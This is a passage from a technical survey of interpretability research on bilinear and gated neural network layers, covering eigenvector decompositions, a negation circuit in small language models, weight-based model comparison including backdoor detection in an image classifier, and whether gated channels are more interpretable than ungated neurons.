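Oozeer and colleagues also tried keeping two filters for every output channel of the convolutional layers, and performance recovered fully. But these layers have no readout, so each output is a single bilinear channel. A channel's interaction matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so keeping two filters removes nothing. They observe the two eigenvalues too, and conclude that the channels are not an informative basis for this decomposition. Keeping one filter per channel does change the layers, and the mouse then still solved the maze but took longer.

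In a detector for cheese in one particular position, the largest positive filter responds to many patterns, but most strongly to cheese. The largest negative filter suppresses the responses to other patterns, so the two together act as a cheese detector, which neither does alone.

### Reading word patterns from the weights

Language models are harder to interpret than image classifiers because their eigenvectors don't correspond to pictures. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg began with a one-layer Transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Its interaction matrix gives a weight to each pair of a current word and an earlier word that attention brings in. Of the 100 largest weights that one attention head contributes to predicting a quotation mark, 99 were for a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or colon.

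They also decomposed the output for "swim", after subtracting the average of nine other verbs to remove what all verbs have in common. One positive eigenvector responds to sentences about water animals. One negative eigenvector responds to water that people don't usually swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. But the largest positive eigenvector is polysemantic. It responds to "love to", after which a verb is likely, and also to putting on clothes, where "swim" would begin "swimsuit".

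### A circuit for "not"

Pearce and colleagues then studied a six-layer TinyStories model with about 33 million parameters, using features from SAEs trained on the inputs and outputs of its bilinear layers. Their main example, which they call the not-good feature, is an output feature in layer 4. It is active at words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't", and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. An almost exactly opposite feature makes negative words more likely after the same words, as in "not bad".

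Two kinds of input feature produce the not-good feature. One kind indicates a negation, and the other makes negative words such as "bad" more likely. Each kind has almost no effect by itself, but together they have a strong effect. So if the model was about to predict "bad" and the current word is "not", the layer pushes the prediction towards "good".

The interaction matrix for this feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. To see why they produce an AND, let n be the strength of the negation and s the strength of the tendency towards negative words. As an idealisation, suppose these correspond to perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the eigenvectors lie exactly halfway between them and halfway between one and the opposite of the other. The output is then

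0.62(s + n)²/2 − 0.66(s − n)²/2 = 1.28sn − 0.02(s² + n²).

The squares nearly cancel, and the product sn remains.

| Negation n | Tendency towards negative words s | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.32 |

In the last row, a negation appears where the model was about to predict a positive word. The output becomes negative, as expected for a feature that promotes positive words. Pearce and colleagues observed this sign in the one positive input feature among the strongest interactions.

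A single bilinear channel can have the same two eigenvalues. By the formula for a channel's eigenvalues, its vectors w and v would need to be nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about −0.03. But the same matrix could also be the sum of many channels. We can't distinguish these cases from the eigenvalues alone, so the circuit may or may not correspond to a channel of the layer.

The approximation with two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 on only the inputs where the feature is active. At 0.76, a straight-line fit explains about 58% of the variation, so the two eigenvectors capture the main idea of the circuit but not all of it. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, so it shows that a readable circuit like this exists, but not how common such circuits are.

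### How many eigenvectors a typical feature needs

Pearce and colleagues also measured the same correlation for many SAE features in three language models. One was the TinyStories model, and the other two had 162 and 335 million parameters and were trained on web text. In each model, they examined a layer about two-thirds of the way through and counted only inputs on which the feature was active.

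The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector per feature, and most features had a correlation above 0.75 with two. The approximation usually worked best for strong activations. Most of these output features therefore depend mainly on one or two directions in the layer's input, although that input has hundreds of dimensions.

This result depends heavily on how long the SAE was trained. For one layer of the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated every feature with two eigenvectors. The loss recovered in the table measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's output.

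| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The usual measures of SAE quality hardly changed, but the mean correlation more than tripled. All five cases used the same language model and differed only in the output directions chosen by the SAE. Whether the layer looks "low rank" therefore depends partly on those directions. One explanation is that longer training brings the SAE's directions closer to those that the layer computes in a simple way. The correlation was still rising at the end, so we don't know where it would level off.

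The findings from these experiments concern eigenvectors and SAE features. An interaction matrix adds up the contributions of all the channels, so the eigenvectors and features would be the same for any other set of channels that computed the same function. None of the experiments therefore shows that the layer's own channels are interpretable.

### Bilinear attention and comparisons between whole models

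The language models above still used ordinary attention, which turns its scores into weights with an exponential function. That function isn't a polynomial, so the decomposition stops at each attention layer. Bilinear attention removes this obstacle. It computes two sets of queries and keys, and the weight that position i gives to position j is

(qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ).

A Transformer whose attention and feed-forward layers are both of this polynomial kind is sometimes called a tensor transformer. The elementwise product in bilinear attention doesn't fix the axes of the queries and keys, because it multiplies two tables whose rows and columns are positions in the text. Each entry is a dot product, of q and k in one table and of q′ and k′ in the other, so rotating both vectors in a pair together leaves it unchanged.

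Bilinear attention can also take less computation on long texts. The weight above equals the dot product of two longer vectors. One contains every product of a coordinate of q with a coordinate of q′, and the other does the same for k and k′. The model can therefore keep a running sum over positions instead of comparing every pair. With 128 coordinates per head, the longer vectors have 16,384 entries, so this saves computation only for texts longer than roughly that many tokens. However, the table of weights has rank at most 16,384, a limit that ordinary attention doesn't have.

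*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to compare networks through their weights. Comparing the weight matrices entry by entry doesn't work well, because different weights can compute the same function. In the earlier example, two layers both compute x₁² + x₂², one with W and V equal to the identity and one with both rotated by 45 degrees. If we put all of each layer's weights into one vector, the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.80.

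Their measure, tensor similarity, compares the functions instead. It multiplies the outputs of the two models, averages the result over normally distributed inputs and rescales it so that identical functions score 1. For polynomial models, the average can be computed exactly from the weights, without sampling. The two layers in our example score 1. The functions x₁² and x₂² score ⅓, because the average of x₁²x₂² is 1 and the average of x₁⁴ is 3.

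Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether this can reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They trained a one-layer bilinear classifier on pictures of house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the pictures and labelling those pictures as 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on normal test pictures was 81%. The table shows how clearly each measure separates the versions of the model saved before the backdoor from those saved after it.

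| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal pictures | 0.09 |
| Entry-by-entry comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on pictures with the trigger | 0.62 |

Looking at pictures with the trigger works best, but only someone who already knows the trigger can do that. Tensor similarity needs no pictures and identifies the affected digit. But it needs an earlier version of the model for comparison, so it can't detect a backdoor in a single model of unknown origin. It also averages over inputs that don't look like pictures, so it can register differences that never matter in practice.

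Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied tensor similarity to 101 saved versions of a two-layer Transformer with bilinear attention, trained on a large text collection. Tensor similarity divided the training into distinct phases, whereas the other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments provide stronger evidence that something changed than of which components are responsible.

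### Removing one skill without harming others

Bilinear networks may also be easier to edit. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) study problems with an algebraic structure, such as modular arithmetic and rotations in space. They report that bilinear networks can forget a chosen task with less damage to the others than ReLU networks can, and that they extrapolate better when applying a learned step many times.

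Their explanation concerns how an interaction matrix Q changes during training. Suppose that training moves Q towards a target matrix and that both are sums of the same perpendicular components, with strengths cᵢ in Q and sᵢ in the target. Each strength then changes at a rate

−(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly the two branches already represent component i. No other component appears in this expression, so we could set one target strength to zero and train that component away without affecting the rest.

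The derivation assumes that Q already consists of the target's components, which is much of what makes the result attractive. It also assumes that training compares Q with the target matrix directly. Real training compares outputs on data, and correlated inputs can make the components influence one another again. Nema and colleagues don't recommend bilinear layers as a general replacement for other layers, and the tasks they chose favour networks that multiply.

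### The cost of leaving out the activation function

These methods are of limited use if bilinear models perform much worse than others. In Shazeer's 2020 comparison, the bilinear layer did better than ungated layers with ReLU or GELU and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues repeated part of this comparison with six-layer TinyStories models of about 30 million parameters.

| Training | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
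|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When trained on the same amount of data, the bilinear model has a loss 0.016 higher than the SwiGLU model, which makes its perplexity about 1.6% higher. SwiGLU reaches the bilinear model's loss with 6% less training. When both train for the same amount of time, the difference almost vanishes because the bilinear layer requires less computation. Pearce and colleagues note that more efficient code for the activation functions could change this speed advantage.

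The gap is clearer for the image networks of Dooms and colleagues. Their summary describes bilinear and ReLU networks as equally accurate, but the bilinear networks' accuracy was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points lower at every depth.

| Network | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

Longer training may not close this gap when data is scarce. Dooms and colleagues observed that more passes over the same data help ReLU networks but sometimes do not help bilinear networks.

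Converting an existing model avoids most of the compute needed to train a new one. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg first tried this with TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned it on about 105 million tokens, either removing the curvature of the gate function at once or reducing it gradually. Both versions ended with the same loss.

In a longer experiment, Pearce and colleagues removed the curvature gradually over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. For comparison, they gave the original model the same additional training without changing its gates. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher, or about 5% in perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion used about 1/7,500 as many tokens as the original training and ran on a single graphics card. They did not decompose the converted model, so the largest language model they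 decomposed is still the one with 335 million parameters.

There is less evidence about Transformers that also have bilinear attention. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite earlier work in which these models perform about as well as standard ones, but they say the main limitation of their method is that it requires such architectures. They write that there would be no incentive to adopt these models widely if they turn out to perform worse at large scale, though the models could still be useful as test cases for interpretability.

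## Whether gated channels match interpretable features more often than ungated neurons

The eigenvectors of a bilinear layer are often readable, but we learn little from them about its individual channels. To find out whether gating makes channels easier to interpret, we have to score the channels and compare their scores with those from an ungated network. Most of the evidence so far lacks this comparison. The recurrent cells that track quotation marks or verb number all came from gated networks, and Gerstner and Schütze studied only gated language models.

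### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose that 60% of the channels in a SwiGLU model are interpretable, compared with 40% in a GELU model. At equal parameter counts, the gated layer has only two thirds as many channels, so the two layers would have the same number of interpretable channels. With the sizes that Shazeer used, 60% of 2,048 channels and 40% of 3,072 channels both come to about 1,229. A study should therefore report the number of interpretable channels as well as their share.

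The two models should also have the same training data and loss. All these conditions are hard to meet together because a gated model usually reaches a lower loss with the same data and number of parameters. We could stop training the gated model early or make the ungated model larger, but then the models would differ in amount of training or number of parameters. A careful study would try both and check that the result holds either way.

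Whoever scores the channels should use the same method for both models and shouldn't know which model a channel came from. They also need to decide which vector to read. In an ungated layer, the obvious choice is the hidden vector after the activation function. In a gated layer, they could read the linear branch, the gate branch or their product. If a channel's linear branch is 1 only for numbers and its gate is 1 only in sentences about dates, the product is 1 only for numbers in sentences about dates. Someone who reads only the gate would find the broad topic of dates and miss the more specific feature.

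The product is the closest counterpart to an ungated hidden vector, because both are what the readout receives. Unlike a ReLU activation, the product can be negative, and both signs can carry meaning, as in the OLMo-7B channel that affects the word "when". Scoring the two signs separately therefore gives a gated channel two chances to match a feature, compared with one for a ReLU channel.

Finally, a fair test needs a control for the axes. After training, we can multiply the hidden vector by a random rotation and score the new coordinates in the same way. The rotated vector contains the same information, so any difference in the scores must come from the choice of axes. Suppose the results were as follows:

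| Network | Interpretable channels | Interpretable coordinates after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | 60% | 30% |
| Ungated | 40% | 10% |

In this made-up case, the gated channels score higher than the ungated neurons, but the axes score 30 percentage points higher than other directions in both networks. Gating would have made features easier to find in every direction without increasing the axes' advantage.

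No published study appears to have scored the channels of otherwise matched ReLU, GELU, SwiGLU and bilinear language models for interpretability. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, trained GELU and SwiGLU language models with equal compute, but compared only their perplexity.

### A regression task with known features

The most direct comparison uses small networks and artificial data. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 channels, using ReLU, GELU, ReGLU or SwiGLU. Each input x belongs to one of several clusters, and the network has to predict the number

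y = g(vᵀx) + noise.

Both the direction v and the function g depend on the cluster. The function is quadratic, cubic, a sine or a tanh. The inputs in a cluster lie around a mean μ, so the network needs μ to recognise the cluster and v to predict the answer. The training data don't include the cluster labels.

There are three versions of the task, each with 500,000 training examples:

1. There are 25 clusters in 60 dimensions. Each μ and each v lies along its own input coordinate, and ten more coordinates are irrelevant.
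2. There are 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, so the directions of different clusters overlap.
3. The clusters have the same means as in the second version, but the answer depends on three directions per cluster instead of one.

If a channel handles only one cluster, its weights should lie in the plane spanned by that cluster's μ and v, which are perpendicular and have length 1. Abedsoltan and colleagues measure this with a specialisation score,

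S = √((wᵀμ)² + (wᵀv)²) / |w|,

where w is the channel's weight vector. They take the cluster with the highest score and call the channel specialised if that score is at least 0.9. For example, a vector of length 1 with components 0.6 along μ and 0.7 along v has a score of 0.92. (In the third version, the formula includes all three predictive directions.) A gated channel has two weight vectors, and both must score at least 0.9 for the same cluster.

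The second score, monosemanticity, measures how selectively a specialised channel responds to its own cluster. It is the channel's average squared activation on that cluster divided by the sum of its average squared activations on every cluster. A channel that is active only on its own cluster scores 1, and one that responds equally to 50 clusters scores 0.02. For gated channels, the activation is the product of the two branches.

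The scores cover only active channels, the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total importance. An ungated neuron's importance is the size of its readout weight times the length of its weight vector w. For a gated channel, the geometric mean of the lengths of its two weight vectors replaces the length of w. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Version | Layer | Active channels | Specialised, share of active | Mean monosemanticity of specialised channels | Specialised channels with monosemanticity above ½ |
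|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.654 | 65.7% |
| 1 | ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.945 | 95.6% |
| 1 | GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.442 | 45.7% |
| 1 | SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.665 | 71.8% |
| 2 | ReLU | 3,332 | 22.2% | 0.969 | 99.5% |
| 2 | ReGLU | 399 | 75.3% | 0.985 | 99.2% |
| 2 | GELU | 502 | 74.6% | 0.660 | 65.4% |
| 2 | SwiGLU | 692 | 39.9% | 0.655 | 68.9% |
| 3 | ReLU | 3,378 | 24.3% | 0.981 | 99.8% |
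| 3 | ReGLU | 387 | 95.2% | 0.996 | 100% |
| 3 | GELU | 1,068 | 70.6% | 0.718 | 79.8% |
| 3 | SwiGLU | 483 | 63.1% | 0.588 | 56.7% |

ReGLU has a higher share of specialised channels than ReLU in all three versions, with the largest gap in the third. In the first version, ReGLU's specialised channels are also much more monosemantic than ReLU's. In the other two, the specialised channels in ReLU are already close to the maximum monosemanticity.

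SwiGLU has a lower share of specialised channels than GELU in every version. Its specialised channels are clearly more monosemantic than GELU's in the first version, about as monosemantic in the second, and less monosemantic in the third. A gate therefore seems to help with ReLU but not consistently with a smooth activation function.

The comparison between SwiGLU and GELU also depends on how we combine the scores. Multiplying the two percentages in each row gives the share of active channels that are specialised and have a monosemanticity score above ½. By this measure, SwiGLU leads by about 41% to 36% in the first version, but GELU leads by 49% to 27% in the second and by 56% to 36% in the third.

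### Shares, counts and training settings

The ReLU networks have several thousand active channels, while the ReGLU networks have about 400. Multiplying the shares by these numbers gives the approximate counts of specialised channels, and the ungated network of each pair always has more:

| Version | ReLU | ReGLU | GELU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 609 | 180 | 335 | 144 |
| 2 | 739 | 300 | 374 | 276 |
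| 3 | 820 | 368 | 754 | 305 |

The gated networks also have about twice as many parameters. Since these networks have only one output, almost all their weights are in the vectors that read the input, and a gated channel has two of these. With the same number of parameters, a gated network would have half as many channels as an ungated one. We can't correct for this by halving the gated network's counts, because most of its channels are inactive.

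The share of specialised channels also depends on which channels count as active. Abedsoltan and colleagues checked their definition by removing all the inactive channels. In the first version, removing about nine tenths of the ReGLU network's channels left its error unchanged at 0.0119. Removing about 217 channels from the ReLU network raised its error from 0.054 to 0.085, although retraining the readout undid the increase. The ReLU network thus spreads its computation over many more channels, and its share of specialised channels is calculated over nearly the whole layer.

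Weight decay may be part of the reason, because it can make unneeded channels inactive. Abedsoltan and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay separately for each kind of network, using validation error. In the second and third versions, this gave ReGLU some weight decay and ReLU none. In the second version, GELU had weight decay and SwiGLU had none, which could partly explain why SwiGLU did so poorly there.

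The four networks all had the same training settings only in the first version. ReGLU still had a much higher share of specialised channels than ReLU there, and SwiGLU had a lower share than GELU, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation.

### One weight vector or two

The specialisation criterion is harder for gated channels to meet because both branches must meet it. If each branch met it 80% of the time, independently of the other, both would meet it only 64% of the time.

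Abedsoltan and colleagues computed a baseline that shows how large this effect can be. They randomised the directions of the trained weight vectors but preserved how much of each vector's length lies in the part of the input space that identifies clusters and how much lies in the part that determines the answer. With a looser cutoff of 0.7 in the second version, 0.93% of the randomised ReLU channels counted as specialised, compared with about 0.0002% of the ReGLU channels.

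This makes ReGLU's lead over ReLU more impressive and SwiGLU's deficit harder to interpret. With the looser cutoff, SwiGLU slightly leads GELU in the third version, 87% to 85%. But GELU still leads 88% to 64% in the first version and 96% to 55% in the second, so the strict cutoff doesn't account for the whole deficit.

A channel can also be selective without counting as specialised. Suppose a gate in the first version of the task has a weight of 1 on its own cluster's mean and −0.2 on each of the other 24 means. The negative weights help close the gate for other clusters, but they lower the score to 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

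The monosemanticity score may be higher for gated channels. Suppose a weight vector gives an output of 2 on its own cluster and 1 on each of 24 others. An ungated ReLU channel then has a score of 4/(4 + 24), or 0.14. If both branches of a ReGLU channel use this vector, the products are 4 and 1, and the score is 16/(16 + 24), or 0.40. The gated channel is more selective only because multiplying the branches increases the contrast, not because its weights match the cluster any better.

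### Better predictions, missing controls and room for every feature

The gated networks also predict more accurately. In the first version, the test error was 0.054 for ReLU, 0.023 for GELU, 0.012 for ReGLU and 0.005 for SwiGLU. A network that solves the task better may have learned the clusters better. Accuracy can't explain the whole pattern, since SwiGLU has the lowest error but a smaller share of specialised channels than GELU. Ruling out an effect of accuracy on the difference between ReLU and ReGLU would require comparing networks with equal errors.

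There was also no rotated control. The random baseline changes the input weights, so it shows that the specialisation isn't due to chance, but not how the channels compare with other directions in the hidden space. A rotated coordinate mixes many channels and has no weight vector of its own, so it has no specialisation score. We could still use its activation to measure how much of its response comes from a single cluster. Rotated coordinates would probably do much worse than the channels in all four networks, but we don't know whether the drop would be larger with gating.

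The network has 4,096 channels for at most 50 clusters, so it can represent them without superposition. The clusters are well separated, and each input belongs to exactly one of them. A language model, by contrast, probably has to represent more features than it has channels, and many features can occur together. A gate that makes channels match features when there are plenty of channels might not do so when features have to share them.

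Channels can also specialise without a gate. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove this for ungated ReLU networks on a simpler version of the task, in which every cluster has the same cubic function. If the starting weights are small enough, then for almost every random choice of their directions, each channel moves close to the plane of a single cluster early in training.

The proof relies on the network's output being almost zero at first, so that the channels hardly affect one another. Each channel turns towards a direction in which its activation correlates strongly with the correct answers. Directions that combine several clusters are unstable, so a small deviation pushes the channel towards one cluster. The theorem concerns only the weights and doesn't guarantee that a channel responds to only one cluster.

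### Small circuits in gated language models

The evidence from large language models comes only from gated networks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of channels that account for a particular behaviour. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 8B, which uses SwiGLU, and took the product of the two branches, before the down-projection, as the channels' activations.

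The model had to choose the right form of a verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Arora and colleagues ranked the channels by their estimated effect on the difference between the scores of the right and wrong forms, and put the highest-ranked ones in the circuit. Then they replaced the values of all other channels with their averages. A circuit is faithful if the score difference stays about the same. It is complete if the difference disappears when the circuit's own channels are replaced instead.

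About 200 channels, counted separately at each position in the text, were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 gated channels each, so this is less than 0.05% of the channels even at a single position. Circuits made of SAE features were about the same size.

This result depends on how one estimates a channel's effect. With integrated gradients, a common method that averages derivatives over several steps between two inputs, the circuits of channels were somewhat larger than those of SAE features. A method called RelP closed the gap. RelP needs only one pass of derivatives because it treats some nonlinear parts of the model as constants. For a SwiGLU channel with linear branch u and gate input g, it fixes the factor s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) at its current value, so that the channel becomes the bilinear product

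h = s·u·g.

Multiplying u by the derivative of h with respect to u gives h, and doing the same for g also gives h, so the two branches together would get credit for 2h. RelP therefore halves the derivatives. For u = 2 and g = 1, h is 1.46, and each branch gets credit for 0.73. Arora and colleagues used these approximations only to choose the circuits, and tested those circuits on the original model.

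Arora and colleagues also compared the hidden channels with the coordinates of the layer's output, after the down-projection. With integrated gradients, circuits made of hidden channels were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. They suggest that this is because the hidden vector has a privileged basis and the output doesn't. That fits the algebra, but the two vectors also differ in other ways. The output has only 4,096 coordinates, and each mixes contributions from all 14,336 channels. Rotating the hidden vector would be a cleaner test, because it would change only the axes.

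Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results, but they are also gated. Without an ungated model as a control, we can't tell whether GELU or ReLU channels would have formed equally small circuits. Arora and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the switch to gated layers let models store more features while staying sparse.

The channels in a small circuit also needn't be monosemantic. A channel that responds to both plural nouns and HTTP requests would work well in a circuit for verb agreement, because the test sentences contain no HTTP requests.

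In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues examined what the channels represent when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 channels with a strong effect and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. The 23 channels fell into six groups, such as channels for Texas and channels that promote the name of a capital. Rescaling the activations in a group changed the model's top prediction in the expected way for five of the six groups.

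They also rescaled a single channel in layer 23 on 50 questions of this kind. For most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state. Some gated channels in a large model therefore have a recognisable role. But the 23 channels are only 9% of the circuit, and were chosen because their descriptions made sense. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many channels for a person to interpret easily.

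### Softmax linear units

An older experiment compared similar language models with and without a different kind of gate. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in ungated layers with

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x).

The softmax replaces each coordinate xᵢ with eˣⁱ and divides it by the sum of these exponentials over all channels, so each channel's gate depends on every channel, and large values suppress small ones. The layer computes the gate from the same vector that the gate multiplies, so unlike a GLU, it has no second weight matrix.

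SoLU strongly favours the axes. The vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2, and a rotation turns one into the other. SoLU turns the first into (1.42, 0, 0, 0), keeping 71% of its length, and the second into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), keeping only 25%. A network can therefore preserve a feature better by giving it its own channel.

People then examined channels from both kinds of model without knowing which was which. They could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of the channels in SoLU models, compared with 35% in the ordinary ones. The gain was smaller in the largest models. Both kinds had about the same loss. This is good evidence that the architecture can affect how readable channels are, but we can't conclude from it whether the gates in SwiGLU have a similar effect.

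SoLU may also make some features that are spread over many channels even harder to interpret. With SoLU alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after the activation. LayerNorm rescales the whole vector to a standard size, so it can amplify features that SoLU has made small. They found evidence that some of the spread-out features survive in this way.

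LayerNorm also cancels the division in the softmax, because it removes any factor that all channels share:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x ⊙ eˣ).

We could therefore leave out the division without changing what the model computes. But this would change the numbers people see when they examine a channel, because they read the values before LayerNorm. Suppose xᵢeˣⁱ is 10 for two inputs, but the softmax divides by 20 for one and by 200 for the other. The channel's SoLU values are then 0.5 and 0.05, and someone looking for its strongest responses would probably notice only the first. Some of the improvement in readability might come from this rescaling rather than from the features the network learned.

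### Sparse activations and the shape of the gate

If gated channels did turn out to be easier to interpret, the reason might be sparsity rather than the product. A channel that is zero for most inputs has fewer chances to respond to unrelated features, whether or not it has a gate.

Schug's layer is much sparser than SwiGLU. It computes P((Wx) ⊙ g(x)), where the gate g(x) is zero for all but eight channels, and the full layer sums several such parts. The linear branch has no activation function, and adding one raised perplexity from 18.2 to 20.6 with Swish and to 21.1 with ReLU. Once the gate's eight channels and their weights are fixed, the rest of the computation is a linear map.

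To see whether these choices are meaningful, Schug trained a four-layer model on TinyStories and compared the gates for different words. Names had similar gates, as did the forms of "to be", and some of the gates most similar to the one for "dog" belonged to other animals. These groups describe sets of channels that work together, so they don't show whether each channel has a meaning of its own. Schug didn't analyse a GELU or SwiGLU model in the same way, so it's unclear how much the sparse gate contributes.

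In the second and third versions of the regression task, whether the activation function is exactly zero for negative inputs affected monosemanticity far more than whether the layer has a gate. Specialised ReLU and ReGLU channels had monosemanticity scores of 0.97 or more, while GELU and SwiGLU channels had scores between 0.59 and 0.72. Changing ReLU to GELU lowered the score by about 0.3, but adding a gate to ReLU raised it by less than 0.02.

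Small responses to other clusters could explain this, because GELU and Swish are slightly negative for negative inputs. Suppose that a channel responds a tenth as strongly to each of 49 other clusters as to its own. Each then contributes 1% as much squared activation, and the score is 1/1.49, or about 0.67. Such a channel would seem readable to most people, so the score may exaggerate the difference between smooth and sharp activation functions.

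Ge and colleagues trained small language models with a gate that falls back towards zero for large inputs but gives nearly the same loss as SwiGLU. Scoring the channels of these models could therefore test the effect of the gate's shape. Ge and colleagues measured how much different parts of the gate's range contribute, but not what the channels respond to.

### Why gated networks train faster

Engineers adopted gated layers because they lower the loss, and one explanation for the lower loss doesn't involve interpretable channels. Lyu and colleagues studied how a training step on one input changes the network's output on others. For inputs i and j, let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of the gradients of the network's two outputs with respect to the weights. If Kᵢⱼ is large, a step that corrects the error on one input also changes the output on the other.

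The eigenvalues of K determine how quickly training removes the errors. In each step, the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. The largest eigenvalue limits how large η can be, and the smallest determines how slowly the last errors disappear. Training is therefore fastest when the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, is small.

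For wide two-layer networks with random starting weights, Lyu and colleagues show that adding a gate approximately multiplies Kᵢⱼ by xᵢ·xⱼ/d, where d is the number of input coordinates. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, each with squared length d, this factor is 1 on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere.

| Network | Rows of K | Eigenvalues | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1) | 1.6 and 0.4 | 4 |
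| Gated | (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1) | 1.3 and 0.7 | 1.9 |

If η is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, each step shrinks the slower part of the error to 75% of its size without the gate and to 46% with it. For n random inputs, where n > d + 1, the condition number grows in proportion to n/d in the ReLU network but only to n/d² in the ReGLU network.

The theory also predicts that ReLU networks can learn faster at first, before ReGLU networks overtake them. Lyu and colleagues observed this in small networks, and found that gated layers lowered the condition number in GPT-2 and in an image Transformer. Gated and ungated models with the same training loss had about the same gap between training loss and loss on new data, so the gate mainly helped the models fit the training data faster.

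This explanation doesn't require a channel to match a feature. The theory describes extremely wide networks whose weights hardly move during training, so their channels stay close to their random starting directions, yet gating still speeds up training. The regression networks of Abedsoltan and colleagues started from very small weights, and their channels did turn towards the clusters, so the theory probably doesn't describe them well.

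Faster training could still make a gated network's channels look more specialised than an ungated network's, because the gated network may have learned more after the same number of steps. In the second and third versions of the regression task, most runs lasted at least 50,000 steps and stopped when the validation error was no longer improving or at 200,000 steps. Faster training alone is therefore less likely to explain ReGLU's lead, but the networks still ended with different errors.
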